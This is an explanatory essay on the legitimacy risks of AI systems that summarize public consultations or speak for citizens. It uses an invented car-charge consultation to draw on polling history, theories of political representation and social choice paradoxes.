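# Legitimacy risks when AI systems summarize or speak for public opinion

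## How AI systems come to speak for a public

An AI mediator is an AI system that conveys citizens' views to a decision-maker by summarizing, drafting or speaking on their behalf. Governments use such systems to summarize comments from public consultations. Researchers use them to write statements that a divided group might accept, and companies offer simulated people who answer questions in place of real ones. Eventually someone treats the output as public opinion. Whether anyone should is a question of legitimacy, and opinion pollsters have faced a version of it since the 1930s.

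AI mediators take on three roles. The first is the summarizer, which condenses what participants wrote into a shorter account. One example is VoicesView, the subject of *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026). A resident picks a local issue, and the tool retrieves what speakers told the council about it, writes a summary, and cites the comments behind each point. Governments have used the same technique for national consultations, including Canada's consultation on AI.

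Other systems draft a group statement, a text that expresses a position members of a group can jointly endorse. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes a 2023 project in which participants discussed policy on the online platform Remesh and voted on some of each other's statements. Software estimated how each person would have judged the statements they had not seen. A language model then summarized the least divisive statements and wrote new policy proposals from them. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, drafts group statements for small discussion groups.

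A stand-in is an AI agent that answers, argues or votes in place of a particular person or type of person. One kind is the simulated focus group, whose likely customers are political campaigns. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes the promise that a campaign could question hundreds or thousands of artificial voters, each with an age, ethnicity, region and religion, without talking to a real person.

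Large language models do all this work. They are neural networks that developers first train to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in vast amounts of text, then train further to follow instructions and perform tasks such as summarizing. To get a summary, an operator gives the model the comments and an instruction. The model then produces text one token at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it.

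Summarizing several thousand comments usually takes more than one step. In the Recursive Public project, which built on Taiwan's vTaiwan consultations, a language model extracted the main arguments and grouped similar ones, and a second tool plotted them so that arguments with similar meanings appeared near each other. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* classifies such tools as "sense-making", along with software that labels comments and picks out unusual ones. A model can then write prose from the groups. People decide how many groups there should be, how big a group must be to get a sentence, and how long the text may run. Unless they also build in a count, the word "most" in the output may not be based on a tally.

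### From 5,000 comments to "the public wants"

Take an invented case. A city of one million adults may get a charge on cars that enter its center, and the transport ministry invites comments online. Five thousand people volunteer one. Of these, 3,500 support the charge and 1,500 oppose it, and the opponents include 200 night-shift workers who have no bus at the hours they travel. A language model reduces the comments to six sentences:

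> Most respondents support the charge, and they expect cleaner air and faster buses. Three in ten oppose it, and most of them object to the cost. A smaller group, mainly night-shift workers, has no bus when they travel. Many on both sides want the revenue spent on public transport.

The minister reads this and tells a reporter that the public wants the charge.

Every sentence of the summary is true of the 5,000 people who wrote in, but the summary could still misrepresent the public. Suppose that 400,000 of the city's adults favor the charge and 600,000 oppose it. The 3,500 supporters who wrote in are 0.875 percent of all supporters, and the 1,500 opponents who wrote in are 0.25 percent of all opponents. Supporters were therefore three and a half times as likely to write in, which made a 40 percent minority look like a 70 percent majority. The comments alone would not reveal this error, and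 a better language model would write the same summary.

This is a failure of selection, because the people who took part differ from the public they supposedly represent. More comments would not fix it, since 50,000 people who volunteered at the same relative rates would also split 70 to 30. The best-known real case is the American magazine *Literary Digest*, which collected 2,376,523 straw votes by mail before the 1936 presidential election. It had drawn its mailing lists from owners of cars and telephones during the Depression. According to Time's *The Press*, it backed the wrong candidate and missed the popular vote by 19 percent.

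Fidelity is how accurately an output reports what the participants said, including their disagreements. Suppose the model had written "Some respondents raised practical concerns" instead of describing the problem with the night buses. The minister would miss a problem that a single late bus route might solve, and the 200 people who described it would have wasted their time. Anyone who has the comments can catch this kind of error by comparing them with the summary, but they can't detect a skewed selection that way. A fair assessment also compares the model with officials who have thousands of comments to read, and Lazar and Manuali think it plausible that the officials' reading loses information and carries bias too.

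An output has authority to the extent that officials, media or citizens treat it as the voice of a group. In the hypothetical case, the output gains authority when the minister replaces "respondents" with "the public". The psychologist Floyd Allport criticized this way of speaking in his 1937 paper *Toward a Science of Public Opinion*. He gave the phrase "the public wants so and so" as an example of a fallacy, because often only part of the public wants the thing in question.

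Even when selection and fidelity are sound, an official may claim authority from the public's views without having used them. Colombia's government held a consultation on its AI roadmap and then stated that citizens' feedback had improved the document. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports that the final version came out six days after the consultation closed, with the draft's structure and content intact. Poll figures can also gain authority when no one was surveyed. In October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data, after major aggregators, including *The New York Times*, had picked up its numbers. *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found the firm's polls in AI platforms' answers about some 15 midterm races.

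### Deserved acceptance and actual acceptance

Whether it would matter if everyone in the city believed the minister depends on which kind of legitimacy is at stake. A process or claim has normative legitimacy if it deserves acceptance, whatever people think of it, and perceived legitimacy if people in fact accept it as rightful. If opponents of the charge conclude that they are outnumbered and give in, the minister's claim has perceived legitimacy, even though it rests on a mistake about what residents think.

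In the VoicesView study of 72 participants in Ann Arbor and Seattle, the share who agreed that local government hears their voice rose from 28 to 46 percent after they used the tool, although the councils had done nothing new to earn the increase. The share who agreed that speakers at council meetings advocate for issues they care about rose from 49 to 62 percent, but their belief that those speakers influence the council hardly changed. Feeling heard is only one part of perceived legitimacy, and some of the gain may reflect better information, since more participants could also identify their city's rules for public comment afterwards.

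Whether people see a process as legitimate can also depend on whether they like the result. One participant in the study behind *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) said, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". A procedure does not become fairer because someone's side won, so this reaction is poor evidence about normative legitimacy.

People can disagree about what would make acceptance deserved. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), a paper on how the public might write rules for AI systems, lists usable conditions: credible representation, materials and proceedings that are public and open to review, and institutions with a duty to consider the result, respond to it, and either adopt it or justify departing from it. The invented consultation fails the first condition. To meet the others, the ministry would have to publish the comments beside the summary and answer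 the night-shift workers.

Governments have a motive to use tools that make people feel heard, whether or not officials consider what they say, because few people expect public consultations to change government decisions. In the OECD's 2023 trust survey, fewer than one in three people expected their government to adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation, a smaller share than in 2021.

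### The polling precedent

George Gallup thought polls could correct the kind of skew that misled the minister. In 1936 he and two rival pollsters forecast Franklin Roosevelt's victory with far fewer respondents than the *Literary Digest*, because they tried to make their samples resemble the electorate. *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy* (Igo, 2006) recounts that Gallup liked to quote the Victorian writer James Bryce, who had looked forward to a day when the majority's will would be "ascertainable at all times". Gallup thought polls would let ordinary people speak for themselves and expose the pressure groups he described as "minorities representing themselves as the majority". A decent poll on the car charge would have done that.

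Early opinion polls fell short of the hopes for them. Igo shows that pollsters' ideas about women, workers, immigrants and African Americans influenced whom they looked for, and that they answered to newspapers and corporate clients as well as to scientific standards. Their reports portrayed the public as more harmonious than it could have been. Better sampling could in principle correct much of this, but two sociologists raised deeper objections, doubting that even a perfect sample would measure public opinion.

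In a paper presented to American sociologists in December 1947 and reprinted in *Symbolic Interactionism* (1969), Herbert Blumer argued that pollsters had never worked out what public opinion was. Some defined it as whatever polls measure. Blumer held that opinion in a working society forms through groups of unequal power, such as unions, companies and farmers' organizations, and reaches officials through letters, lobbies and delegations. An official has to judge who holds a view, how strongly, and what they will do about it. A poll leaves all of this out and counts separate individuals equally, so it can't distinguish an archbishop from an itinerant laborer. Blumer thought polls predict elections well because voting is a sum of separate and equal acts.

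Defenders of polling can reply that polls should give everyone equal weight because officials ought to hear the laborer as clearly as the archbishop. Blumer anticipated this reply and called it a plea about what public opinion should be, not proof that polls measure what it is. His distinction is sound, but the democratic case for polling still works as an argument about whom officials should heed.

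In a 1972 lecture, *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), Pierre Bourdieu granted that pollsters' samples were mostly sound but disputed three of their assumptions: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have the same value, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. When he and his colleagues searched the files of French polling institutes, they found more than 200 questions on education since the upheavals of May 1968, compared with fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1963. The institutes asked about education once it became a problem for people in power. A respondent who had never thought about a question, or who took it to mean something else, would still be counted in the percentages.

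Bourdieu's point about people who do not answer applies directly to consultations. He gave the example of a sample in which 20 percent favor the government, 50 percent do not, and 30 percent give no reply. If an analyst leaves out the last group, the result becomes 29 percent in favor and 71 percent against, which makes the public look more decided than it is. In the city with the car charge, 995,000 people gave no reply. Bourdieu thought that politicians gained most from such figures, and that they now claimed to have public opinion on their side as they had once claimed to have God.

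Blumer and Bourdieu both held that polls partly make the opinion they report, Blumer because the method supplies its own definition of what it measures, and Bourdieu because the questions and the arithmetic manufacture a consensus. Neither claim requires that published polls change anyone's mind. Pollsters had a reasonable answer to that separate charge, known as the "bandwagon" effect. GI Roundtable's *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946) cites a Gallup finding from the 1944 campaign that 71 percent of voters expected Roosevelt to win, yet the civilian vote split only about 53 to 47 in his favor. But voters choosing a president have usually thought about the question, and Bourdieu was worried about people who have not.

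### What language models add

A poll puts fixed questions to people and returns percentages. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that language models are new in their ability to take in open-ended text and produce new syntheses from it. This partly answers Bourdieu's objection. No questionnaire about a car charge would have asked about buses at four in the morning, but in an open consultation the people who need those buses can raise the matter themselves. The ministry still chose the topic, though, and now the answer can be invented as well as the question. Poll respondents at least ticked the words that appear in the report, whereas none of the 5,000 respondents here wrote any of the six sentences. Anyone can also compute the margin of error for a random sample, but a summary paragraph has no comparable measure until someone devises a test for it.

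Language models can also supply opinions that nobody gave. The Remesh project filled in participants' judgments on statements they had not seen, and using a model to stand in for a respondent extends the same idea to whole people. Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise* describes an extreme case, in which a computer interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. Gallup's method had faults, but it required asking people for their opinions. YouGov (2026), a major polling company, now markets "digital twins" of real people alongside its surveys.

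Revel and Pénigaud conclude that no collective will exists apart from the procedure that describes it, and that people should use these outputs as compasses to show possible directions, not as fixed markers that prescribe a route. They warn especially against letting them bind anyone or justify decisions after the fact. The minister could have used the six sentences this way by telling the reporter that most of those who wrote in liked the charge, that there was a problem with night buses, and that the ministry did not yet know what everyone else thought.

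## Political theory: who may speak for others

When the minister said that the public wants the car charge, the claim was made on behalf of a million adults, nearly all of whom had said nothing. Elected politicians constantly make such claims, and people mostly let them because voters chose these politicians and can remove them, but nobody elected the summary behind this one. Political theorists disagree about what could give such a summary any standing to speak for people, and part of the disagreement is over what "represent" means.

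### Pitkin's four views

Most discussions start from Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*, which defines representing as making something present again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the four views of representation that Pitkin distinguished. The formalistic view is about institutions and covers authorization, in which people give another the right to speak or act for them, and accountability, in which they can demand reasons from the representative and sanction or replace it. Neither sets a standard for how well the representative behaves between being authorized and being held to account.

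On the descriptive view, representatives should resemble the people they represent, as when a parliament has the same share of renters as the country. On the symbolic view, representation depends on whether people accept the representative as standing for them. Pitkin leaned towards the substantive view, on which representatives serve the interests of the people they represent and stay "responsive to them".

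In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, Fossen (2019) takes responsiveness to mean that representatives must be able to justify what they do by the interests of the people they represent, who owe them no justification in return. This does not require obedience. A representative may disagree with constituents about what their interests are, since either side can be wrong. But on Fossen's reading, someone who claims to put constituents first and ignores their criticism is not representing them at all.

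A summarizer can produce output that resembles the public but meets few other standards of representation. The output gives information about people, which is all Pitkin thought descriptive representation did. She wrote that it "entails neither authorization nor accountability", in a passage quoted by the political scientist Henry Farrell in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*. Farrell was writing about OpenAI's call for proposals for a "democratic process" to decide how AI systems should behave. A broadly representative group would deliberate, but the results would not bind the company. The public would not have delegated anything to the group, and its members would probably have dispersed before outsiders learned what they had decided. Farrell suspects, though he calls the idea speculative, that engineers like this model of democracy because a good sample resembles the compressed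 representations of data they build at work.

He objects to passing off information as democratic control. Reporting accurately on other people doesn't require their permission. A journalist can report what 5,000 public comments contain without asking the commenters, and the ministry can likewise publish a faithful summary. The problem arises when someone uses the summary as more than a report.

Group statements are different because members can adopt or reject a draft. If they read it and vote for it, they have authorized that text, and the software's role is comparable to that of a clerk who drafts a resolution. Their authorization covers only the wording they saw and the people who voted for it, not a later rewrite or residents who did not take part.

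An AI stand-in comes closest to acting for someone, because it argues or votes in that person's place. A person who sets up and instructs an agent has authorized it, and keeps some control by being able to switch it off. When a campaign builds an artificial voter from a profile, the people who fit that profile have not authorized the artificial voter and cannot dismiss it.

Accountability is harder for an AI stand-in to satisfy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two meanings of accountability: explaining what one did and why, and facing a penalty for doing it badly. A language model can generate reasons on request, but they may not describe what produced its vote. Losing office would not penalize the model, so any penalty has to fall on the people who run it.

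### Who makes the claim

Pitkin's critics say she treated the people being represented as already known. Saward (2006) argues in *The Representative Claim* that politicians cannot simply observe what a constituency wants, because they first have to describe the constituency in a particular way. He therefore studies representative claims, which are claims made to an audience that someone or something speaks for a group.

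Each claim has five parts. A maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which relates to a referent. In one of Saward's examples, a member of parliament (the maker) offers themselves (the subject) to their constituency (the audience) as the embodiment of its interests (the object). The referent is the actual district and its people. The object is only a picture of them, and Saward says it is no closer to the real thing than a Rembrandt self-portrait was to Rembrandt. The maker and the subject can be different people, as when someone claims that the singer Bono symbolizes the needs of indebted countries.

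The car charge involves several claims with different makers:

| Maker | Subject | Object | Referent | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry, publishing the summary | The summary | Respondents who mostly favor the charge | The 5,000 people who wrote in | The minister and other readers |
| The minister, talking to a reporter | The minister | A public that wants the charge | The city's million adults | Newspaper readers |
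| A company selling the software | The software | Residents whose views a tool can capture | Residents of any client city | Officials who might buy it |

The language model wrote the words but is not counted as a maker here. Saward's makers put a claim forward and try to get an audience to accept it, whereas the model's text stays in a file until an official releases it. The model could arguably be included, since Saward counts scriptwriters and spin doctors among the people who shape these claims, and it does a scriptwriter's job.

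The developer is a more plausible maker of the claim than the model, since its settings may decide how many people must share a concern before the summary mentions it. But a developer that never saw the comments has claimed nothing about this city. It should answer for what it told the ministry about the tool. The agency that publishes the summary makes the claim in it, and the minister makes the larger claim about the public. It would be a poor defense for the agency to say that none of its staff read all 5,000 comments, because that would mean it vouched for a summary it had not checked.

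A summary can also create a group. Two hundred people wrote separately about buses, and the software that sorted their comments described them as "a smaller group, mainly night-shift workers". They may never have thought of themselves as a group. Saward regards this as normal in politics, where someone has to make a constituency visible before anyone can address it. The description might help the workers if a union noticed it and organized them. If the software had filed their comments under "cost", the summary would not have identified them as a group.

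The ministry cannot easily defend itself by saying that it only speaks *about* residents and not *for* them. In her 1991 essay *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, which Saward quotes, Linda Alcoff argues that people who speak about others also represent those others' needs, goals and situation, and even who they are. She argues that speakers do not first discover people's true selves and then report what they found.

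Her argument still allows some descriptions to be better than others. Anyone with the comments can check that 3,500 people supported the charge. Saying that most opponents object to the cost takes more interpretation, and saying what "the public" wants takes far more, even if the public has a single view. Saward also thinks truth matters, but warns that people who demand perfectly faithful representation from politics will always be disappointed.

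Saward relies on the audience's freedom to challenge a claim's maker by asking, "who are you to tell me what I want?" In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, portrayed the British as deeply concerned about immigration, and in Saward's judgment the vote did not support this portrayal. When a summary goes only to a minister, the people it describes never see it and so cannot dispute it. Saward warned in 2006 that claims can silence the people they describe, and that elites with privileged access to the technology of claim-making can use claims as weapons. His warning fits a ministry that owns both the comments and the summarizer.

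### How a portrait becomes a spokesperson

Fossen thinks Saward's scheme blurs two meanings of "represent", and he separates them with a courtroom example. A lawyer represents her client before the court, which is a relation between two people. In her closing statement, she also represents him as an innocent bystander, which is a relation among three things: the statement, the client, and how the statement portrays him. Fossen calls the third element the characterization, which Saward did not list separately among his five parts.

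A summary represents people only in the second way. It represents the respondents *as* mostly in favor of the charge. An official might shorten this to "the summary represents the respondents", which sounds equivalent but could also describe a spokesperson. At the next meeting, someone asks what residents would say to a higher charge, and a colleague answers by reading from the summary. The colleague is now using the summary in place of a delegation, although nobody decided that it should have that role.

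Fossen uses the example of a retirees' association spokesperson to show why the difference matters. The spokesperson says that she speaks for the elderly, that they deserve to enjoy their pensions, and that the government should drop its plan to raise the retirement age. An opponent can ask who she is to speak for the elderly, deny that they are being treated unfairly, or argue for the higher retirement age. Someone who wins one of these arguments may still lose the others. A developer that answers every complaint about AI summaries with a better fidelity score is defending its description of the residents, which doesn't answer a resident who asks what entitles it to speak for them.

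Fossen considers the objection that acting for people always involves portraying them. For example, a lawyer who cross-examines a witness implies that her client has an interest in exposing the witness as untrustworthy. Fossen accepts this, but the portrayal is something she does in her role, and the role itself is still a relation between only her and her client. Portraying people also doesn't amount to acting for them, since a prosecutor describes the defendant to the jury without acting for him.

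### Authority that nobody gave

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Rehfeld's 2006 general theory of representation holds that someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one, whether or not the represented agree. This explains how people can hold the position without deserving it. On Rehfeld's account, if officials accept a summary as the residents' representative, it becomes their representative, whatever the residents think.

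Salkin (2021) goes further in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, which argues that people who speak or act for others without formal election or selection can be representatives without even knowing it. She reads Rehfeld as still expecting such people to affirm that they have become representatives. Her main example is Martin Luther King Jr., who said he had neither started nor suggested the Montgomery bus boycott. On its fourth day, in December 1955, the mayor asked a delegation who its spokesman was, and everyone looked at King.

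Salkin lists signs that this has happened. An audience may attribute a speaker's words to a whole group, treat the speaker as a credible source about it, rely on the speaker to learn what its members want, or invite the speaker to stand in for them. She also imagines a scholar who studies tornado damage in one neighborhood for years, becomes well known, and is invited to speak about the residents. Over time, audiences take the scholar to speak for them. Salkin writes about people and groups, so applying her account to a document extends it. But the ministry's analysts are in much the same position as the scholar, and audiences can treat their summary in all the ways she lists.

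One item on that list makes it hard to draw a clear line between informing and representing. A minister who relies on a summary to learn what residents want is already showing one of Salkin's signs, even if the minister thinks of the summary only as information. A practical test is how the minister responds when a resident disagrees with the summary. The summary is still a report if the minister treats the resident's word as new evidence, but it has replaced the residents if the minister replies that they have already been heard.

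Officials can also feign this kind of acceptance. During the boycott, Montgomery's mayor met three little-known Black ministers who did not belong to King's organization, and then announced a settlement. Salkin concludes that the mayor did not believe they spoke for the city's Black residents, but acted as if he did to make others believe it. A transport minister does something similar by quoting the summary as the public's voice while knowing that the comments are skewed. Other audiences may then accept the claim because somebody else already has. Salkin warns that they can copy an error this way, much as poll aggregators did with Wedgewood's invented surveys.

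An audience's attention does not give a speaker all the powers that a group's authorization would. In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin argues that only a representative whom the group has authorized can make concessions on its behalf. Her *Democracy within, justice without* (2022) describes how Booker T. Washington told an audience of Black and white Southerners in Atlanta in 1895 that agitating for social equality was folly, and pledged his race's patient help to white Southerners. No election had given him the right to offer this, but W. E. B. Du Bois, one of his most enduring critics, called him "the one recognized spokesman of his ten million fellows".

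The car charge summary could lead to the same mistake, because it reports that many people on both sides want the revenue spent on public transport. Opponents have not offered to accept the charge if the money goes to buses, but a minister could read the summary that way. Opponents may want any revenue spent on buses and still want no charge, and a summarizer has no power to bargain for them.

Salkin gives duties to both sides of the relationship. An audience may treat someone as speaking for a group only if it is reasonable to think that the person knows enough, is willing, and has the group's authorization or would get it. Any standing presumption against treating the person this way must also have been overcome. The minister's remark fails the first condition, because nobody could reasonably think the summary contains enough about the people who did not write in.

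Those who speak for a group have duties that grow with their power to influence how audiences see it. When they speak for oppressed or marginalized people, Salkin says, they must consult them, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. She developed these duties for groups that have few other ways to be heard. The night-shift workers may be such a group, and the duties also make sense for the other respondents. A model cannot have duties, so these fall on the ministry. It could send the draft summary to the people who commented, ask them what is wrong with it, and print the disagreements that remain.

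### A perfect predictor and a cautious summary

Suppose a company builds a stand-in for a resident called Ana from her messages and purchases, without asking her. It answers every political question exactly as she would after thinking it over, though no existing stand-in is this accurate. The city asks it about the car charge and records a yes. *Informal Political Representation* (Salkin, 2018) opens with a version of this worry, that someone may now be "making agreements on your behalf" without your knowledge.

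The stand-in resembles Ana perfectly and gives the city the answer she would have given. She can still object, because predicting that she would say yes does not mean she has said it, just as correctly guessing that a friend would lend a car does not mean the friend has lent it. Ana also has no way to dismiss the stand-in. If the company altered it next month, the city might never find out, since it uses the stand-in to avoid asking her.

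Mansbridge's model of representation seems to support the use of the stand-in. People can choose a representative who already wants what they want, so they need fewer threats to keep that person in line. Ana's stand-in matches her better than any politician could. But in Mansbridge's model, people choose their representative, and both sides keep asking each other questions to find out whether they still agree. Ana neither chose her stand-in nor exchanged such questions with it.

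A perfect predictor would also correctly predict whether Ana wants it to speak for her. If it predicts that she does not, a city that trusts its prediction about the charge should trust this one too. If it predicts that she does, the city can say that she *would* authorize it, which partly meets Salkin's test for audiences. That could justify using the stand-in to anticipate her concerns, but not counting its answer as her vote or as her consent to a compromise, because for that she would have to actually authorize it.

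Now suppose the ministry publishes a careful summary, which says that 3,500 of the 5,000 people who chose to comment support the charge and that their views may differ from the city's. A newspaper runs the headline "City backs car charge". The ministry described only the respondents, but the newspaper presented their view as the city's, so on Saward's scheme the newspaper is the maker of the false claim. A reader who says "the comments were never a vote" is objecting to the headline, not the summary.

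Salkin distinguishes between whether an audience treats something as speaking for a group and whether it has good reason to. Readers have no good reason to treat the ministry's summary as the people's voice, but their belief still gives it an authority that the ministry did not seek, and can shift the debate and discourage opponents.

Salkin calls people in this position conscripted. Those with a lot of influence may have a duty to disavow the role, unless doing so would burden them unreasonably. Correcting a headline is very little burden for a ministry, though one that wants the charge will be tempted to stay quiet. The ministry's caveat was enough when it published, but once it sees the headline and says nothing, it starts to share the blame.

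### Pollsters and campaign groups

Nobody elects pollsters or campaign groups, yet they speak about the public every day. If AI mediators need authorization, it seems that Gallup and every tenants' union do too. *Reimagining parliamentary representation* (Judge, 2024) gives this objection to requiring authorization a theoretical basis. Pitkin held that representation comes from how a whole political system works, and Mansbridge adds that parties, interest groups, charities and the media all represent citizens alongside elected politicians. On this view, an unauthorized speaker can be acceptable because voters can still remove the politicians who listen to it.

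Salkin goes further and defends unelected spokespeople because they can voice interests that legislatures neglect and negotiate for people with few other routes to power. She concedes that critics make serious charges against them, including that they are inaccurate, make groups look more uniform than they are, and answer to nobody. Her response is to give spokespeople duties rather than ban them. The objection therefore defeats a blanket rule that nobody may speak about the public without its authorization.

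Pollsters mostly portray people rather than act for them, so they need less permission. They are also under some pressure to be accurate. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane's list of accountability mechanisms for international actors, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes scrutiny by peers and fear of a damaged reputation. Pollsters face both, since rivals survey the same electorate and elections expose bad forecasts. The Wedgewood case shows that these checks can work slowly. They may not apply at all to a summary of a government consultation if nobody else holds the comments.

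Campaign groups act for people, but officials know these groups are partisan and can also hear from their opponents. A ministry's summary looks neutral and takes the place of both supporters and opponents. The ministry also chose the tool, wrote the instructions and reads the result, so it makes the claim and is a large part of its audience. Salkin's list of objectionable motives for seeking out a spokesperson includes wanting to appear concerned about a group and wanting to avoid dealing with it directly. A summary can help officials do both, even if they don't intend to.

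The same software would raise fewer problems if the night-shift workers used it themselves. If they drafted a joint letter with a language model, then read, corrected and signed it, officials would receive a letter from 200 people who had authorized every word. The minister could still reject it, but would have to tell the workers why.

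## Political theory: whether the public has one view to report

Suppose every adult in the city authorized the ministry to report what the public wants, and the ministry knew each person's opinion exactly. Nobody could then complain that the ministry had left people out, misunderstood them or spoken without permission. The ministry might still have no single answer to report, because several reasonable ways of combining opinions can give different results.

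### Seven voters and three options

Revel and Pénigaud illustrate this with a standard problem from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into a group decision. Seven voters rank three options, *a*, *b* and *c*, which in the city could be a high charge, a low charge and no charge, respectively.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
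| 4 | *a* (high charge) | *b* (low charge) | *c* (no charge) |
| 2 | *b* (low charge) | *c* (no charge) | *a* (high charge) |
| 1 | *c* (no charge) | *b* (low charge) | *a* (high charge) |

Plurality voting counts only first choices, so the high charge wins with four votes. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third:

- *a* gets 4 × 2 = 8 points.
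- *b* gets (4 × 1) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 9 points.
- *c* gets (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 4 points.

The low charge therefore wins by nine points to eight, although only two of the seven people rank it first. It does well because nobody ranks it last, whereas three rank the high charge last.

The result depends on how much a second place counts. If a first place earns 1 point and a second place earns *t*, the high charge gets 4 points and the low charge gets 2 + 5*t*, so the low charge wins whenever *t* is above 0.4. Plurality voting sets *t* at 0 and the Borda count sets it at 0.5, and the ballots give no basis for deciding which value is right.

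The conclusion that the group wants the high charge depends on a belief in majority rule, which the ballots alone can't justify. Many people would accept that conclusion, since four out of seven is a majority and the high charge would also beat either alternative in a straight vote. But majority rule sometimes gives no answer. Suppose one person ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c*, another ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, and a third ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*. Two of the three prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c*, and two prefer *c* to *a*. Whichever option the ministry reports as the group's choice, two of the three people prefer the same alternative. This is known as Condorcet's paradox.

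A written summary can hide the choice of rule. "Most people want the high charge" and "a low charge is the option with the widest acceptance" are both fair descriptions of the seven voters, if people can accept their second choice. A language model will probably write something like the first sentence if its operator asks for the main view, and something like the second if the operator asks for common ground. The minister who reads the summary may never see that instruction.

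Some software uses a rule that favors agreement between opposing groups. In an example from Revel and Pénigaud, 80 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans approve of another. A tool that looks for support on both sides selects the second statement. Yet if the two groups are the same size, 45 percent of all participants approve of the first statement and only 32.5 percent approve of the second. A tool can also publish a slate of statements in proportion to their support. This avoids picking one winner but still requires a rule for choosing the slate.

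### Accurate sentences that add up to a false conclusion

Rankings treat each issue separately, but people usually have reasons for their opinions, and those reasons create another problem. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees of a worker-owned company who must decide whether to give up a pay raise to buy a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They agree that this is worth doing only if the danger is serious, the measure would work, and they can afford to go without the raise.

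| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the raise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (3–0) |

Each worker reasons correctly, rejecting one of the premises and so voting against giving up the raise. But each premise has majority support, and together the premises imply that the workers should give up the raise.

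Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. One majority can find that a valid contract existed and another that the defendant's conduct breached it, while only one judge in three finds the defendant liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. If the workers vote on the premises and draw the conclusion from the results, they adopt a policy that all three oppose. If they vote only on the conclusion, they get the decision they want, but it is inconsistent with the majority's views on the premises. They could also restore consistency by overruling the majority on one premise, but this too ignores what most of them think.

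Better voting procedures can't remove the difficulty entirely. List and Pettit assume that each person takes a position on every proposition, never accepts both a proposition and its negation, and accepts whatever follows from what they already accept. They prove that no procedure can always give the group judgments with the same properties if it must also work for any combination of such individual views, treat everyone equally, and decide every proposition by the same rule, using only people's judgments on that proposition. The result holds whenever the propositions include two separate claims and the claim that both are true. Their companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*, explains why this needed its own proof. Kenneth Arrow had already shown that Condorcet's paradox reflects a general problem with choosing among three or more options, but his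 theorem does not apply straightforwardly to judgments about logically connected propositions.

The dilemma matters for AI summaries because many are organized by theme. A summarizer could accurately write that most workers consider the danger serious, that most expect the guard to work, and that most could manage without the raise. A manager would reasonably conclude that the staff would accept the sacrifice, even though none of them would. Someone who checked each sentence against the workers' comments would find no errors.

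The same could happen with the car charge if separate majorities thought that traffic was a serious problem, that a charge would reduce it, and that drivers could afford to pay. Software that splits comments into arguments before grouping them makes the mistake harder to catch, because it may no longer record which arguments came from the same person. The remedy is to keep that link and report how many people hold the whole combination of views, which for the workers' three premises is zero.

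A summary has an advantage here over a court, which has to give a verdict. It can report that four of seven people put the high charge first and three put it last, or that no worker would give up the raise, without naming a winner. Even if the public has no single view, a summary can still report its opinions accurately.

### Why an output may inform but not bind

Revel and Pénigaud use the voting example to support their view that AI outputs should serve as compasses. The argument has three steps:

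1. The collective will is indeterminate: there is no fact about what the public wants that is independent of every procedure for finding out.
2. Any synthesis of people's opinions is therefore, at best, one reasonable representation of that will.
3. A reasonable representation may inform a decision, but it should not bind anyone.

Besides citing conflicting voting rules, Revel and Pénigaud argue for indeterminacy by noting that what people say they want depends on how they are asked. A secret ballot protects voters from coercion, while a public vote makes them answer for their choices, so the same people may vote differently in each. Revel and Pénigaud see no neutral way to decide which result is the real collective will. Theorists also disagree about what the term means. Jean-Jacques Rousseau used "general will" both for the result of a majority vote under certain conditions and for what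 each person would decide after due reflection.

A summary of public opinion can be plainly wrong even if no summary is uniquely right. If 95 percent of the city opposed the charge, both privately and publicly, no sensible rule would produce a summary showing support for it. Revel and Pénigaud allow for this in their definition of a reasonable representation, which involves interpretation and may be mistaken, but must respond to independent evidence and change when people's preferences really change.

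The step from "one representation among several" to "should not bind" needs more support, because elections have the same weakness. A different voting system might have produced a different parliament, yet citizens still have to obey the laws that the actual parliament passes. Revel and Pénigaud raise this objection themselves, asking why a sophisticated AI process should not replace voting if voting is imperfect too. They answer with reasons mostly unrelated to indeterminacy.

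One advantage of voting is that everybody can see how "one person, one vote" works and knows that others can see it too. Voters also decide for themselves how to turn their preferences into numbers. A language model turns comments into a conclusion through calculations that people can't readily interpret, so Revel and Pénigaud doubt that anyone could give informed consent to its use in binding decisions. Officials could ask the model to trace its conclusion back to the comments, but its explanation might be invented or shaped by the way they asked. But anyone who doubts an election result can repeat the arithmetic, even in countries that allocate seats with formulas few voters could explain.

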